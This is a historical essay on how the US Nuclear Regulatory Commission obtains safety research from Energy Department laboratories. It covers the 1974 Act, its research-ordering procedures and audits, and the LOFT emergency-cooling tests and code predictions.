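Emergency cooling illustrates the intended division of labour. The manufacturer designs the cooling system, tests it, and writes a computer program to predict its performance. The NRC checks whether the tests are sound and whether anything is missing. It can also pay for a separate experiment to test the program's predictions. If the application falls short in some important way, the NRC refuses the licence rather than improving the design or carrying out the missing tests for the applicant.

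One reason for this limit was that the conferees wanted the applicant to bear the whole burden of proving that a plant was safe. They still expected the NRC to check applicants' claims, so it needed staff who were good enough to notice when data were missing or an experiment was badly done. The conferees also wrote that nothing should keep the NRC from the data it needed.

Their other reason was a conflict of interest. They wrote that a regulator should never be in a position "to generate, and then have to defend, basic design data of its own". If the NRC's scientists worked out a better shape for a fuel assembly and a manufacturer adopted it, the NRC would have to review its own idea, and it would be embarrassing to find a fault. The AEC had been in much the same position with reactors it had helped to develop.

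This is a good reason not to let a regulator design reactors, but a weak reason not to let it own a laboratory. A regulator with its own test reactor could check other people's designs without producing any of its own. If the NRC paid ERDA's contractors to do an experiment and then relied on the results, it would have to defend them in a hearing just as if its own staff had produced them. This kind of conflict depends on the subject of the research and very little on who owns the laboratory.

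In discussing research, the conferees also left out the opposite conflict. ERDA would develop reactors, and its laboratories would do much of the work of checking whether reactors were safe. The contractors who ran those laboratories would depend on ERDA for most of their income. Two years earlier, testimony by Haire and others had shown how such dependence could affect what researchers published.

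Checking and development are also hard to separate exactly. The research that the AEC had promised with its emergency cooling rule would confirm how large the safety margin was, which is the regulator's job. But if the margin was larger than expected, the regulator could relax the rule. That would benefit the companies that built and ran reactors, so arguably they should have paid for the experiments.

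The limit's legal force was also uncertain. The Energy Reorganization Act uses the words "confirmatory assessment" in the clause about transferring staff, but not in section 205, which sets out the research office's duties and lets it do or commission any research the NRC considers necessary for its regulatory work. Section 205 does not forbid the NRC to build a laboratory. That prohibition is in the conferees' explanation, which is not law, although agencies and courts use such explanations to interpret laws.

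### What ERDA owed the regulator

Since the NRC would have no laboratories of its own, Congress gave it a claim on other people's. Section 205 placed three duties on ERDA and on every other federal agency:

- They had to cooperate with the NRC in setting priorities for the research it asked for.
- They had to supply the research that the NRC considered necessary and requested, either in their own facilities or through a contractor, with the NRC paying the cost.
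- They had to consult the NRC on research that concerned them both, and give it the information and physical access it needed to build up its expertise.

ERDA's duty to supply the NRC with research was the biggest change from the AEC, where Shaw's division had not felt obliged to run a sufficient safety programme. Under section 205, the NRC decided what research was necessary, and ERDA could not refuse a request for lack of interest in the question.

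The Senate committee thought that the regulator's projects should take priority over others when the safety of commercial plants justified it. It also wrote that ERDA had a special obligation to make its facilities available because it would operate all the nuclear research facilities.

The 1974 Act gave the NRC physical access to ERDA's facilities. The Atomic Energy Act already entitled the regulator to information, but the committee found nothing in it that guaranteed the right to enter a site and watch an experiment. The committee's example was the Fast Flux Test Facility, a reactor that the AEC was building to test fuel and materials for the breeder. If the regulator's researchers could observe safety tests there, they would understand the breeder long before a company applied for a licence to build one, and the committee expected this to speed up licensing. This access gave the NRC no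 authority over the test reactor, whose safety remained ERDA's responsibility. A separate section of the Act dealt with which of ERDA's reactors the NRC could license.

Section 205 required agencies to "cooperate" on priorities, but it set no deadlines and did not name anyone to settle disputes. If ERDA said that its best people were busy until next year, the NRC could complain to Congress or the White House, but the section gave it no other remedy. The duty to supply research also depended on the NRC's ability to pay for it, so a cut to the NRC's budget would reduce the research it could get even if ERDA cooperated fully.

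Section 305 of the Act stated that the NRC's funding should reflect the need for effective regulation as the nuclear industry grew. The AEC was forecasting about 1,000 reactors by 2000, so this looked like a promise that the funding would grow rapidly. Section 306 required the Comptroller General, who audits the government for Congress, to report within five years on how well the NRC was working.

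### Thirty to one, or forty-eight to one

The day before Ford signed the Act, the budget office told him that in fiscal year 1975 ERDA would have $4,193 million and 7,124 employees, and the NRC would have about $140 million and 1,900 employees. ERDA would have about 30 times as much money as the NRC but less than four times as many staff. Both ratios are misleading, because one overstates the difference between the agencies and the other understates it.

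The Senate Committee on Government Operations had published a breakdown in June using the budget office's then-current figures, which differed slightly from those of October.

| Where the resources came from | Money, fiscal year 1975 ($ million) | Government employees |
|---|---:|---:|
| AEC: military development and production | 1,542 | |
| AEC: civilian energy, mostly nuclear | 1,453 | |
| AEC: physical, biomedical and environmental research | 554 | |
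| AEC: support for all programmes | 230 | |
| **AEC total** | **3,779** | **5,988** |
| Department of the Interior | 372 | 1,106 |
| National Science Foundation | 37 | 13 |
| **ERDA total** | **4,188** | **7,107** |
| **Regulator total** | **140** | **1,923** |

The largest item in ERDA's budget was military work, which had nothing to do with licensing power plants. Without it, ERDA had about 19 times as much money as the regulator. The fairest comparison is probably with the AEC's civilian energy programmes, which were mostly nuclear. Their budget was about ten times the regulator's, a third of the ratio in the headline figures.

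The headline ratio greatly understates the difference in staff because the table leaves out the roughly 85,000 contractor employees who went to ERDA with the AEC's laboratories and weapons plants. With them, ERDA's workforce was about 92,000, or 48 times the regulator's. Many of these contractor employees made weapons or enriched uranium, so the number of reactor experts was much smaller. But nearly all the people who could do a safety experiment were contractor employees.

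A history of the AEC gives different staff figures, 6,320 for ERDA and 1,970 for the NRC, for a total of 8,290. That total is closer to the 7,883 permanent staff that the 1975 budget request allowed for the AEC alone than to the 9,024 that the budget office expected at the two new agencies together. The history most likely counts only the people who came from the AEC and leaves out the 1,100 or so from the Department of the Interior.

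The regulator's budget was $140 million, of which $125.4 million was for operating costs, more than double the $54.4 million for the AEC's licensing side the year before. Most of the increase was $53 million for safety research, which had previously been in the budget of the AEC's other side. Without research, operating costs rose by a third, to $72.4 million.

The growth in staff was also partly due to earlier plans. The number of regulatory employees was to rise from 1,400 to 1,923, but the AEC had asked for 1,745 before accounting for the reorganisation. The separation accounted for fewer than 200 of the new positions.

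The $53 million for research made up about 42 per cent of the NRC's operating budget, and 54 managers could expect to oversee about $1 million of it each. Since contractors did all the existing work, mostly at sites that were going to ERDA, much of the money was likely to go to ERDA's laboratories. But the $53 million equalled little more than 1 per cent of ERDA's own budget, so most of its laboratories had no financial reason to put the NRC's work first.

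### A laboratory for the regulator

The case for keeping the laboratories together was that they did research for many purposes. At Oak Ridge and Argonne, the people who understood overheated fuel worked alongside metallurgists, chemists and physicists on other projects. Giving the NRC only the safety researchers would have cut them off from colleagues and equipment they needed. Giving it a whole laboratory would have made the regulator run a lot of science unrelated to regulation, and ERDA would have lost some scientists it needed for the new energy programme.

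The Senate committee's stated reason was that the development side had spent decades managing these expensive sites, while the licensing staff had never managed anything similar. The committee also did not want the regulator's research office to duplicate ERDA's work or deprive ERDA of resources. Buying research would let the regulator choose among several laboratories. If it had a single laboratory of its own, it would be tempted to send every question there, including those that others could answer better.

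None of this applied very well to two test reactors in Idaho, LOFT and the Power Burst Facility, which existed mainly to study accidents in light-water reactors. LOFT, still unfinished, was designed for pipe-break tests. The Power Burst Facility could subject nuclear fuel to sudden surges of power to see how it failed. The committee acknowledged that the two reactors would be of little use to ERDA's own reactor programmes, which concentrated on the breeder and a gas-cooled design. It wanted ERDA to operate them primarily for research that the regulator managed.

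ERDA would own two facilities it had little use for, and the NRC, which needed them, would have to ask for time on them. LOFT had already been delayed for years under an owner with other priorities. Giving both facilities to the NRC would have taken very little from ERDA's development work. This seems to be the strongest argument in the debate for giving the regulator its own laboratory.

There were practical objections even to giving the NRC these two reactors. Both stood on a large site that ERDA would run, so the NRC would have depended on ERDA for many services. The NRC would also have become a reactor operator, and someone else would have had to make sure that its reactor was safe. These problems look manageable for two facilities, but they would have been much worse for an entire laboratory.

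Congress answered the same question differently for another regulator in the bill, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The administration wanted to move most of the EPA's pollution control research to ERDA. According to Senator Edmund Muskie, this was $105 million of a $112 million budget. In May 1974 Muskie and another member of the committee, Jacob Javits, wrote to their colleagues to object. They argued that an agency needed good research to set sensible limits on pollution, and that it had to help develop control technology in order to understand it.

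Senator Henry Jackson, who wanted ERDA to have a comprehensive programme, was less sure. He agreed that the EPA needed a "confirmatory research capability". But he did not want ERDA shut out of research on cars or coal-fired power stations, because cars used about 40 per cent of the country's oil and coal-fired stations were the best hope of replacing some of it. Muskie answered that ERDA could build its own expertise without taking the EPA's. He added that many of the people working on cleaner engines also gave technical advice to those who wrote the emission rules, so moving them would weaken the rules.

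Muskie largely won. The final Act gave ERDA the development of new kinds of car engine, but the EPA kept its regulatory research and its programme on pollution from power stations and factories. In his letter, Muskie had cited the new nuclear research office as a precedent, arguing that if the Senate was giving one regulator its own research, it should not take research away from another.

The two cases were less alike than he suggested. The EPA already had a research programme that its supporters only had to keep, while the nuclear regulator had almost none, and its supporters would have had to take facilities from an agency that everyone wanted to be strong. In both cases most of the research stayed where it was, which probably explains the outcome better than any theory about how much research a regulator ought to do.

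The NRC could also have hired a few dozen scientists to check computer programs, a cheaper option that people arguing about laboratories overlooked. Much of the dispute over emergency cooling had been about such programs, and a regulator can run a program, compare its results with other people's experiments and find its mistakes without a test reactor. Scientists on the NRC's payroll would not have depended on ERDA for their jobs. Section 205 allowed the NRC to hire them, because it let the research office do research as well as buy it. In June the budget office had not yet decided how many research staff the regulator would get, and the Act did not set a minimum.

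## How the regulator commissions research from the promoter's laboratories

The 1974 Act entitled the NRC to obtain research from ERDA's laboratories but left the two agencies to work out how. They first negotiated over LOFT, an unfinished test reactor in Idaho. The General Accounting Office examined the talks at the request of the Senate committee that had shaped much of the Act. Its *Development of Interagency Relationships in the Regulation of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (1976) describes an agreement that gave the NRC most of what it wanted, though ERDA kept some control.

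The NRC and ERDA signed a memorandum on LOFT on 8 August 1975. The NRC would decide what the experiments needed to measure, design them directly with ERDA's contractor, and keep technical control of them. It also planned to station its own people in Idaho. ERDA assured the NRC that LOFT was, for the time being, dedicated to the NRC's programme. This was a big improvement on the licensing staff's position under Shaw.

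ERDA kept the power to check that the NRC and the contractor had allowed enough resources for each project, because it didn't want the contractor to take people off ERDA's research to finish the NRC's. It also kept the power to review the safety of LOFT's activities. GAO thought either power could affect the cost, timing or aims of the NRC's experiments. The NRC's negotiator considered the memorandum the best the NRC could have expected. He told GAO that ERDA had the advantage in all these negotiations because it managed the facilities and the contracts.

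The two agencies soon disagreed about what they had signed, including who could modify the reactor and who was responsible for running what. In December 1975 they gave up trying to write a single detailed agreement. Staff in Idaho had to refer unresolved disputes "promptly" to the two headquarters, but the negotiators had not defined "promptly" or decided what would happen if the headquarters disagreed too. NRC officials suggested that the president's budget office or Congress could settle such a dispute, though the NRC had never asked the budget office to do so.

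GAO recommended detailed procedures for running the experiments and resolving disputes, especially since the NRC intended to use the LOFT memorandum as the model for all the others. GAO was warning about what might happen and gave no example of ERDA blocking an experiment. The memoranda did not necessarily become more binding with time. Raymond Furstenau, a later director of the NRC's research office, signed one with DOE that expressly created no legal obligation for either agency.

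ERDA had also acquired the licensing side's old laboratory in New Brunswick, and by 1976 the NRC was negotiating to have its samples of nuclear material analysed there. GAO found that the NRC was going to give the laboratory considerably more money than the analyses required. The NRC agreed to work out its fair share from fiscal year 1977.

### From a question to a signed order

In February 1978 the NRC and DOE, which had by then absorbed ERDA, signed a general memorandum on research, and the NRC developed an ordering procedure to go with it. A draft of the procedure from about 1980 survives in the same file as a memo by an NRC section leader, Shapaker (1980), *Franklin Research Center (FRC) Performance Evaluation*. Management Directive 11.7 (NRC, 2017) set out a much longer version of the procedure and applied a 1998 update of the memorandum.

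In one case, the NRC had a DOE laboratory examine radioactive metal from the salvaged lid of a power reactor's vessel, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010). To judge how often plants should inspect such lids, the licensing staff might want to know how they crack. They would take that question to the research office.

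Under the 1980 draft, the research office would normally have to fund a project through the annual budget, although it could move money around in an emergency. Each February, the NRC's offices also sent DOE an estimate of the work they would want from each laboratory over the next five years. This helped DOE plan its staffing, but nobody could forecast a surprise such as the semiscale results, so an urgent question might reach a laboratory whose experts were already busy.

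The research office would then choose a project manager, a technical employee who oversees the job from start to finish. The 2017 directive uses the title "contracting officer's representative" for this role. A separate contracting officer signs the agreement and approves any change in its cost or scope.

The project manager has to consider whether the NRC's own staff, private companies or others could do the work. Choosing a DOE laboratory requires at least one of six reasons. Most of them concern skills, equipment or experience that other suppliers lack, and another is urgency. The last, which has little to do with the NRC's question, is that DOE or the NRC has decided the work helps to maintain a capability the country would need in a national emergency. DOE also refuses work that would put its laboratories in direct competition with private companies, so the project manager normally has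 to certify that the job would not do this.

The statement of work comes next and describes what the laboratory must do and deliver. The NRC calls it "the most important element of the entire agreement" and gives the project manager sole responsibility for writing it. The project manager may talk to the laboratory beforehand about methods and equipment. For the reactor lid, the laboratory's metallurgists could warn the manager against requesting something their instruments can't measure. The laboratory could also use these talks to steer the project towards the experiment it most wants to do.

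If the job will cost $150,000 or more, the NRC project manager estimates the price and keeps the figure from the laboratory. The laboratory then submits a proposal that explains its method, staffing and costs. The NRC compares the proposal with its estimate and negotiates with the laboratory. In the 1980 draft, the office that had asked the research question took part in these talks, so the licensing staff could object if the proposed experiment would not answer it.

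Up to this point, most of the people who could delay the job worked for the NRC. Under the 1980 draft, an office had to send any order of $100,000 or more to the other main offices, which had a week to object. A senior group reviewed orders above $500,000. By 2017 a similar group had to approve any project of $1 million or more before the NRC could ask for a proposal.

Finally, both sides have to sign the order. In about 1980 the NRC sent its orders to the manager of the DOE office that supervised the laboratory, and NRC accountants tracked the orders that DOE had rejected or not yet accepted. So DOE could turn down a particular order, even though the Act obliged it to supply the research the NRC requested. But unlike the regulator in Shaw's time, the NRC had its own money and could take the order to another laboratory if one had the right equipment.

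The directive has a faster route for urgent safety work. The two sides can sign an agreement with a statement of work and a rough cost estimate, and the laboratory can start while still writing its proposal. The NRC may not use this route to make up for its own poor planning.

### What DOE controls once work begins

The laboratory does the work under DOE's contract with the company or university that runs it, and the NRC adds its own conditions. The *Interagency Agreement* (2016), under which the NRC paid Oak Ridge to look after old computer programs, includes the NRC's standard conditions.

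A good proposal usually names the scientists who will do the work, and the NRC may have chosen the laboratory because of them. If one of them is likely to be unavailable for more than 30 working days, the laboratory has to tell the NRC and propose a replacement. The NRC can reject the replacement and, if nobody suitable is available, end the project and spend its money elsewhere. But it cannot make the laboratory keep the original scientist on the project, and DOE may need that scientist for more urgent work.

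NRC employees may not supervise the laboratory's scientists or set their schedules, because that would in effect make the scientists government employees. NRC employees can give what the directive calls "technical direction". The project manager may explain a requirement, suggest a line of inquiry or shift the emphasis from one task to another. These instructions must be in writing and can't add new work or raise the cost.

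The NRC gains more influence through funding, because it can pay in instalments and stop work that is going badly. The Oak Ridge agreement ran for five years with a ceiling of $990,000, but the NRC committed only $150,000 at the start. The laboratory had to report its progress, problems and spending every month. Project managers also contribute to the annual performance evaluations of DOE's laboratories.

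The NRC found it harder to check the laboratories' bills. The price of an experiment includes a share of the laboratory's overheads, and can include disposing of radioactive waste and cleaning up a building that the laboratory used only for the NRC. In 2010 the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported that the NRC had never received the results of audits of the laboratories, because its memorandum with DOE did not provide for this. Eight audit reports covering different periods from 2004 to 2007 had identified $11.1 million in questioned or unresolved costs. The auditors could not tell how much of this, if any, concerned the NRC's projects.

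DOE also controls access. Its local security office has to approve a site before the NRC can place secret work there. If the NRC wants a foreign scientist to take part in an experiment, it has to ask DOE in writing and allow time for a review. Since DOE remains responsible for safety at its sites, it can presumably stop an NRC experiment it considers dangerous.

When the metallurgists finish, they send the NRC a report. The NRC must make unclassified technical reports public unless they contain commercial secrets or other sensitive information, and it publishes the main results of its research in a numbered series called NUREG. This helps guard against the kind of suppression that occurred when Shaw's office made Haire's team cut its interpretation of the semiscale tests. Another rule forbids laboratories to propose further work in their technical reports. This keeps them from using the reports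 to solicit more work, but it could also discourage researchers from pointing out that an important experiment is missing.

NRC staff can use the laboratory's findings, and even parts of its text, in the safety evaluation that explains a licensing decision, or use the findings as evidence for a new rule. If the metal from the lid had cracked faster than expected, the staff might have required more frequent inspections. The directive requires the NRC, not its contractors, to make such decisions and take responsibility for them.

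### What a buyer needs to know

NRC employees can meet that responsibility only if they can tell good research from bad. A project manager has to ask the right question, notice an unrealistic price, judge the proposed method and find the mistakes in the final report. The directive therefore requires project managers to have technical expertise in the field.

When the NRC lacks sufficient knowledge of a subject, the directive allows the project manager to write a statement of work that specifies only the results and lets the laboratory choose the method. This works well for a service with an obvious result, such as delivering a database by a certain date. It is riskier for research, because someone who doesn't know how to measure the growth of a crack will have trouble judging whether the laboratory measured it properly. The directive suggests asking an independent reviewer to check the results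 only as a remedy for a conflict of interest, but this would make sense for unfamiliar subjects too.

The NRC can use computer programs to do some of the checking itself, as long as it has the right to use and change them. Under its agreement with Oak Ridge, the NRC owned everything the laboratory delivered.

Using the programs still takes people who understand them. Oak Ridge kept a library of some 2,000 programs and data sets. The NRC had sponsored about 200 of these, mostly old ones that it no longer developed. Laboratory staff tested new versions on sample problems, helped users install them and answered their questions. They also planned to run some of the NRC's current programs on the laboratory's servers, for up to 20 NRC employees. The arrangement was cheap, at less than $200,000 a year, but it meant users with a question about one of the NRC's older programs would usually get their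 answer from Oak Ridge.

Ownership also did not give the NRC full control over who else could use its computer programs. Requests from abroad had to pass export checks. For some programs, including the accident simulator RELAP, the laboratory had to follow the rules of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons.

### How much the NRC buys, and why

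On 13 July 2009 the NRC had 186 active agreements with DOE laboratories, worth a total of $365 million over the life of the agreements. Most ran for one to five years. The NRC Office of the Inspector General listed them by the office that had placed them.

| NRC office | Agreements | Total value ($ million, rounded) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nuclear Regulatory Research | 119 | 151.5 |
| New Reactors | 11 | 147.2 |
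| Nuclear Reactor Regulation | 31 | 28.3 |
| Four other offices | 25 | 38.2 |
| **Total** | **186** | **365.1** |

The research office had placed nearly two-thirds of the agreements but accounted for only 41 per cent of the money. Almost as much came from the Office of New Reactors, which the NRC had set up in 2006 to handle an expected wave of applications for new plants. Its average agreement was worth about $13 million, ten times the research office's average. Congress had argued in 1974 about who would do the regulator's experiments, but by 2009 the laboratories were also helping with routine licensing work. The Pacific Northwest laboratory, for instance, had since 1997 been doing environmental reviews for plants applying to renew their licences.

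The research office itself was probably buying less than its predecessor had. The government had planned to spend $53 million on the regulator's safety research in fiscal year 1975, or about $210 million in 2009 prices. If the office's laboratory agreements in 2009 lasted three or four years on average, they came to between $38 million and $50 million a year. The comparison is rough, because the 1975 figure covers all safety research and the 2009 figure leaves out purchases from companies and universities. Those purchases would have had to be several times larger than the laboratory work to make up the difference.

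The auditors also asked why the NRC had chosen DOE laboratories. In a random sample of 37 agreement files containing 38 justifications, they found 20 weak or inadequate. In 32 cases they found no sign that anyone had considered a private company. One of the weak justifications was for the examination of the reactor lid. The NRC had chosen the laboratory because it had a workshop shielded for radioactive material and could analyse metals, but private companies and non-profit institutes had such facilities too.

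To test the claim that only a laboratory could do the work, the auditors described 18 kinds of job to executives at a private research organisation, who were confident that they could do 12. The auditors acknowledged that this was not proof, and the executives had an obvious interest in saying yes. Even so, the NRC seems to have depended on the laboratories partly out of habit. Reordering from a familiar supplier was easier than looking for a new one, and nobody outside the office placing the order had to review the reasons for agreements below $1 million, which made up nearly 80 per cent of the total.

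The audit mainly assessed value for money and did not examine the quality of the research. A cheaper supplier is not necessarily more independent, since a company that can analyse reactor parts may well have reactor owners among its customers. The laboratories also had outside customers, and in a staff paper the NRC (1998) complained that its projects were competing with commercial work for the laboratories' attention.

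NRC managers agreed with the audit's findings. *Status of Recommendations* (Dingbaum, 2012) reports that by February 2012 they had met the recommendations on considering private companies and on independent review. The 2017 directive reflects both changes. It requires project managers to research the market and contracting officers to approve their reasons for choosing a laboratory. Contracting officers also sign the agreements, which individual offices previously awarded.

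### Other suppliers

The NRC has always had some alternatives to DOE's laboratories. The memo by Shapaker concerns one of them, the Franklin Research Center, which was reviewing leak tests of reactor containments for the NRC in 1980. Such reviews need competent engineers but no test reactor, so many organisations can do them. The NRC also set up a research centre at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas because of conflicts of interest over nuclear waste, and it still sponsors the centre.

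Universities can receive NRC grants, and they also use its computer programs heavily. Requests to the Oak Ridge library could reach about 120 a month, with the most at the start of each semester. University use may help the NRC indirectly, because students who have learned its programs are easier to recruit.

Large experiments are so expensive that the NRC often has to share them. It can contribute to another agency's project in return for the data, and it develops and distributes its main computer programs for analysing accidents through international research projects. In a memorandum on cooperative research, the NRC and DOE agreed to share information and costs where this would benefit both. But sharing an experiment weakens the check that a regulator's research provides. If DOE uses the data to develop a reactor and the NRC uses them to judge it, a mistake in the experiment will affect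 both the design and the review.

### The research office in 2026

On 4 February 2026 the NRC (2026) announced a major reorganisation. According to World Nuclear News' *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission launches reorganisation*, the reorganisation carried out two executive orders by President Donald Trump, one on reforming the NRC and the other on the size of the federal workforce. The research office remained separate and, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC reorganization update*, would take over the NRC's technical training programmes from the personnel office.

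The 1974 Act created the research office by name, as it did the main reactor licensing office, so the NRC can't abolish the research office without a new law. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts the licensing office's legal status with the history of the Office of New Reactors, which the NRC created and later merged back into the licensing office. But the research office could still lose most of the people who know how to judge an experiment.

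The NRC was meanwhile rewriting many of its rules. In a letter to its chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations, along with 71 guidance documents. The committee asked for the technical or scientific basis of every major change and the staff hours each office had spent on each rulemaking. New experiments take years, so the NRC must be relying largely on research it already has.

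The NRC also expects many more applications for advanced reactors, most of which differ from the water-cooled plants it knows best. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, concluded that the NRC needed to improve how it assesses its future staffing needs. In November the NRC announced a rule that limits the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts, to novel designs and important safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the chairmen of both bodies in support of the change. The panel will still review unfamiliar reactors, where gaps in experimental data are most likely to matter.

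The NRC is turning to DOE again for knowledge of advanced reactors. In *Addendum No. 9 to the Memorandum of Understanding*, from late 2025, the two agencies agreed to coordinate their expertise on these reactors and the fuel for them. DOE's laboratories have worked on such fuels and designs for decades, so the people best qualified to answer some of the NRC's questions will be scientists who helped develop the technology.

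## Emergency cooling tests and computer codes at the Idaho laboratory

Emergency cooling is the best case for judging whether a regulator can get independent knowledge from a laboratory it does not own. The AEC had licensed dozens of reactors without knowing how well their emergency cooling would work. The NRC paid for research on the question at a site owned first by ERDA and then by DOE, and relaxed its rules based on the results. Nearly fifteen years passed between the emergency cooling rule of December 1973 and its revision in September 1988.

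### A deliberately pessimistic calculation

The 1973 rule set a limit and prescribed a method. After a loss-of-coolant accident, the metal tubes around the fuel, called the cladding, must not get hotter than 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (1,204°C). This was 100 degrees Fahrenheit stricter than the interim criteria of 1971. Nobody can check such a limit by breaking a pipe at a working power station, so companies had to show by computer that their plants would meet it. Appendix K prescribed how. Among other things, a company had to assume that:

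- the reactor had been running at 102 per cent of its licensed power, to allow for errors in the instruments;
- radioactive decay gave off 20 per cent more heat than the standard estimate;
- the most damaging single equipment failure had disabled part of the emergency cooling system;
- all emergency water injected while steam could still carry it past the core was lost;
- once a spot on the cladding had dried out, ordinary boiling could not resume there until the blowdown was over.

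The first two assumptions multiply, so a core that would really give off 200 megawatts just after shutdown counted as giving off 1.02 × 1.2 × 200, or about 245 megawatts. Engineers call such assumptions conservative because they make the calculated fuel hotter than the real fuel is likely to be.

Kouts, who helped draft the decision behind Appendix K, admits that the appendix became notorious for its detail and caution. He argues that both were necessary because the rule could rely only on the little that the hearings had established. The caution was expensive, since a plant whose calculated temperature came too close to the limit had to run at lower power. The NRC also noted in the Federal Register (1988) that a deliberately cautious calculation is a poor guide to what would actually happen, so engineers who rely on it may design worse cooling systems and write worse instructions for operators.

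According to Kouts, the AEC's promised research would pay off the industry's "mortgage" only if the computer programs were reliable and predicted that the cooling systems would work acceptably.

### Codes from two laboratories

Nuclear engineers call these programs codes. The NRC's two most important codes were RELAP, from the Idaho laboratory, and TRAC, from Los Alamos. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the first Idaho codes grew out of its blowdown tests and used a computing centre built there in 1968.

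A code of this kind divides the reactor's vessel and pipes into many small volumes and moves forward in time by a fraction of a second at each step. At every step it calculates how much water, steam and heat has entered and left each volume. For water and steam the sum is simple:

mass after the step = mass before the step + (flow in − flow out) × length of the step

The flows are difficult to calculate. The code needs separate formulas for how fast water escapes through a broken pipe, how well a mixture of steam and water cools hot metal, and many other processes. Engineers fit these formulas to small experiments, and a formula can fail in conditions the experiments did not cover. RELAP4, the version in use in the 1970s, treated the steam and water in each volume as a uniform mixture. TRAC could treat them as two fluids moving in different directions, and it modelled the reactor vessel in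 three dimensions. This made it better suited to questions such as whether rising steam would hold back falling water.

Engineers use codes for two kinds of calculation. A "best-estimate" calculation is meant to predict what would happen. An "evaluation model" uses the pessimistic assumptions of Appendix K to show that a plant meets the limit.

A regulator with its own code can check a manufacturer's calculations instead of taking them on trust. NRC staff can model the same plant and accident, then compare the results second by second. If the manufacturer's code predicts cooler fuel, they can look for the formula or assumption responsible and ask for the experiments that support it. The regulator's code may be wrong, but two teams working separately are less likely to make the same mistake. In the Federal Register, the NRC concluded from twenty years' experience that "independent analysis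 with independent methodologies is the most effective way" to review a company's new methods.

This only works if someone has compared the codes with a real accident or something close to one, and LOFT was meant to make that comparison possible.

### A small reactor with a broken pipe

The original LOFT project of 1963, a $19.4 million plan, was to melt a reactor. Operators would let the cooling water escape, withhold any emergency water and record what happened. They expected to do this in the winter of 1968. By the time the reactor was ready, the AEC had changed LOFT's purpose to testing emergency cooling. Not everyone was satisfied with the change. GAO's *This Country's Most Expensive Light Water Reactor Safety Test Facility* (1976) collects five consultants' replies to questions from the Senate Committee on Government Operations, including one about why LOFT would not be used for a meltdown.

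The finished reactor produced 50 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 in a commercial plant. Its designers reduced the volumes of water and the widths of the flow paths in roughly the same proportion, one to sixty, so that events would take about as long as in a full-sized plant. The fuel rods contained uranium and had the normal diameter, but at 1.7 metres they were about half the normal length. One working cooling loop represented the three undamaged loops of a four-loop plant, and a second loop had fast-opening valves that simulated the broken pipe. The second loop corrected one of the worst faults of the semiscale equipment, which had only one loop.

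LOFT's nuclear core made it especially valuable, because almost all other large tests of loss-of-coolant accidents used electric heaters. But Fell and Modro (1990), in *An Account of the OECD LOFT Project*, note that the reactor lost relatively more heat to its surroundings than a power plant would, and that water could leak between parts of the vessel in unrealistic ways. These differences from a power plant mattered most in slow accidents and less in a large pipe break, which is over in about a minute.

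### What the thermometers showed

After two years of tests without nuclear heat, the laboratory ran the first nuclear loss-of-coolant test, L2-2, on 9 December 1978. The second, L2-3, followed on 12 May 1979 at higher power, and its hottest fuel rods produced about as much heat per metre as those in a commercial plant. Both tests simulated a complete break in one of the pipes that carry water into the reactor.

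Leach and Linebarger (1979), in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, give the sequence for L2-3. The cladding began to heat up one second after the break and reached its highest temperature, 641°C, at five seconds. By 8.5 seconds, water had wetted and cooled the whole core again. The first emergency pump started only at 14 seconds, and the pressurised tanks that supply most of the early emergency water opened at 16 seconds. Parts of the core then heated up a second time, until emergency water had covered the whole core at 55 seconds.

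The reactor's own water therefore ended the first and highest peak, without any help from the emergency system. At first, water left through the break faster than the pumps in the undamaged loop could replace it. After three or four seconds, the water reaching the break was hot enough to turn partly to steam, which slowed the escape. The pumps then briefly delivered more water than was escaping, and the surplus flowed down the side of the vessel and up through the core.

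This was good news, but it depended on the pumps, which operators had left running, and in a real accident the plant might lose its electricity supply. In June 1982 the laboratory therefore ran L2-5, in which operators switched off the pumps within a second of the break and disconnected the flywheels that would have kept them turning. The early cooling did not occur, and the fuel got hotter. According to the laboratory's report on L2-5, the cladding reached 805°C, and there was no sign of damage to the core.

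| Test | Date | Maximum heat per metre of fuel rod (kW) | Highest cladding temperature | Margin below the 1,204°C limit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| L2-2 | December 1978 | 26 | 516°C | 688°C |
| L2-3 | May 1979 | 39 | 641°C | 563°C |
| L2-5 | June 1982 | 40 | 805°C | 399°C |

The tests also addressed the fear, raised by the semiscale results in 1971, that most of the emergency water would flow out through the break. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989), a study by Austrian, Swiss, German and American researchers, reports that only a small part of the water escaped that way in LOFT.

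The measurements were open to question because technicians had attached the thermometers to the outside of the cladding, where they could act like the fins on a radiator and cool the metal they were measuring. Some engineers wondered whether the early cooling had really happened. After further experiments in Idaho and Europe, Modro and colleagues concluded that it had, but that the thermometers made the highest readings too low. In 1989 researchers still had not agreed on a correction.

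Leach and Linebarger modelled Zion, a large commercial reactor, and expected it to cool early too, with fuel that probably stayed cooler than LOFT's. Fell and Modro, writing eleven years later, thought the early cooling was probably less important at full scale. This disagreement matters less because the cladding in test L2-5 stayed 400°C below the limit without any early cooling. Only a very large thermometer error would eliminate that margin, though LOFT's short core is a reason not to apply the exact figure to a power plant.

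### Predictions made in advance

The NRC also used L2-3 to test the codes, inviting several organisations to predict the result. *Supplement to Quick Look Report for LOFT LOCE L2-3* (Reeder, 1979) lists their predictions alongside the measurements. Two of the participants, Combustion Engineering and Exxon Nuclear, sold reactors or fuel. Another worked for the Electric Power Research Institute, which the utilities funded. The NRC's licensing staff also took part, with a prediction dated the day before the test.

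A large error in the predicted time of the highest temperature shows that the code models some part of the fuel's cooling incorrectly.

| Who made the calculation | Code | Type | Time of highest temperature (seconds after the break) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| *Measured in the test* | | | *5* |
| Idaho laboratory | RELAP4 | Best estimate | 4.5 |
| Los Alamos | TRAC | Best estimate | 40 |
| Los Alamos | TRAC with a different rewetting formula | Best estimate | 5 |
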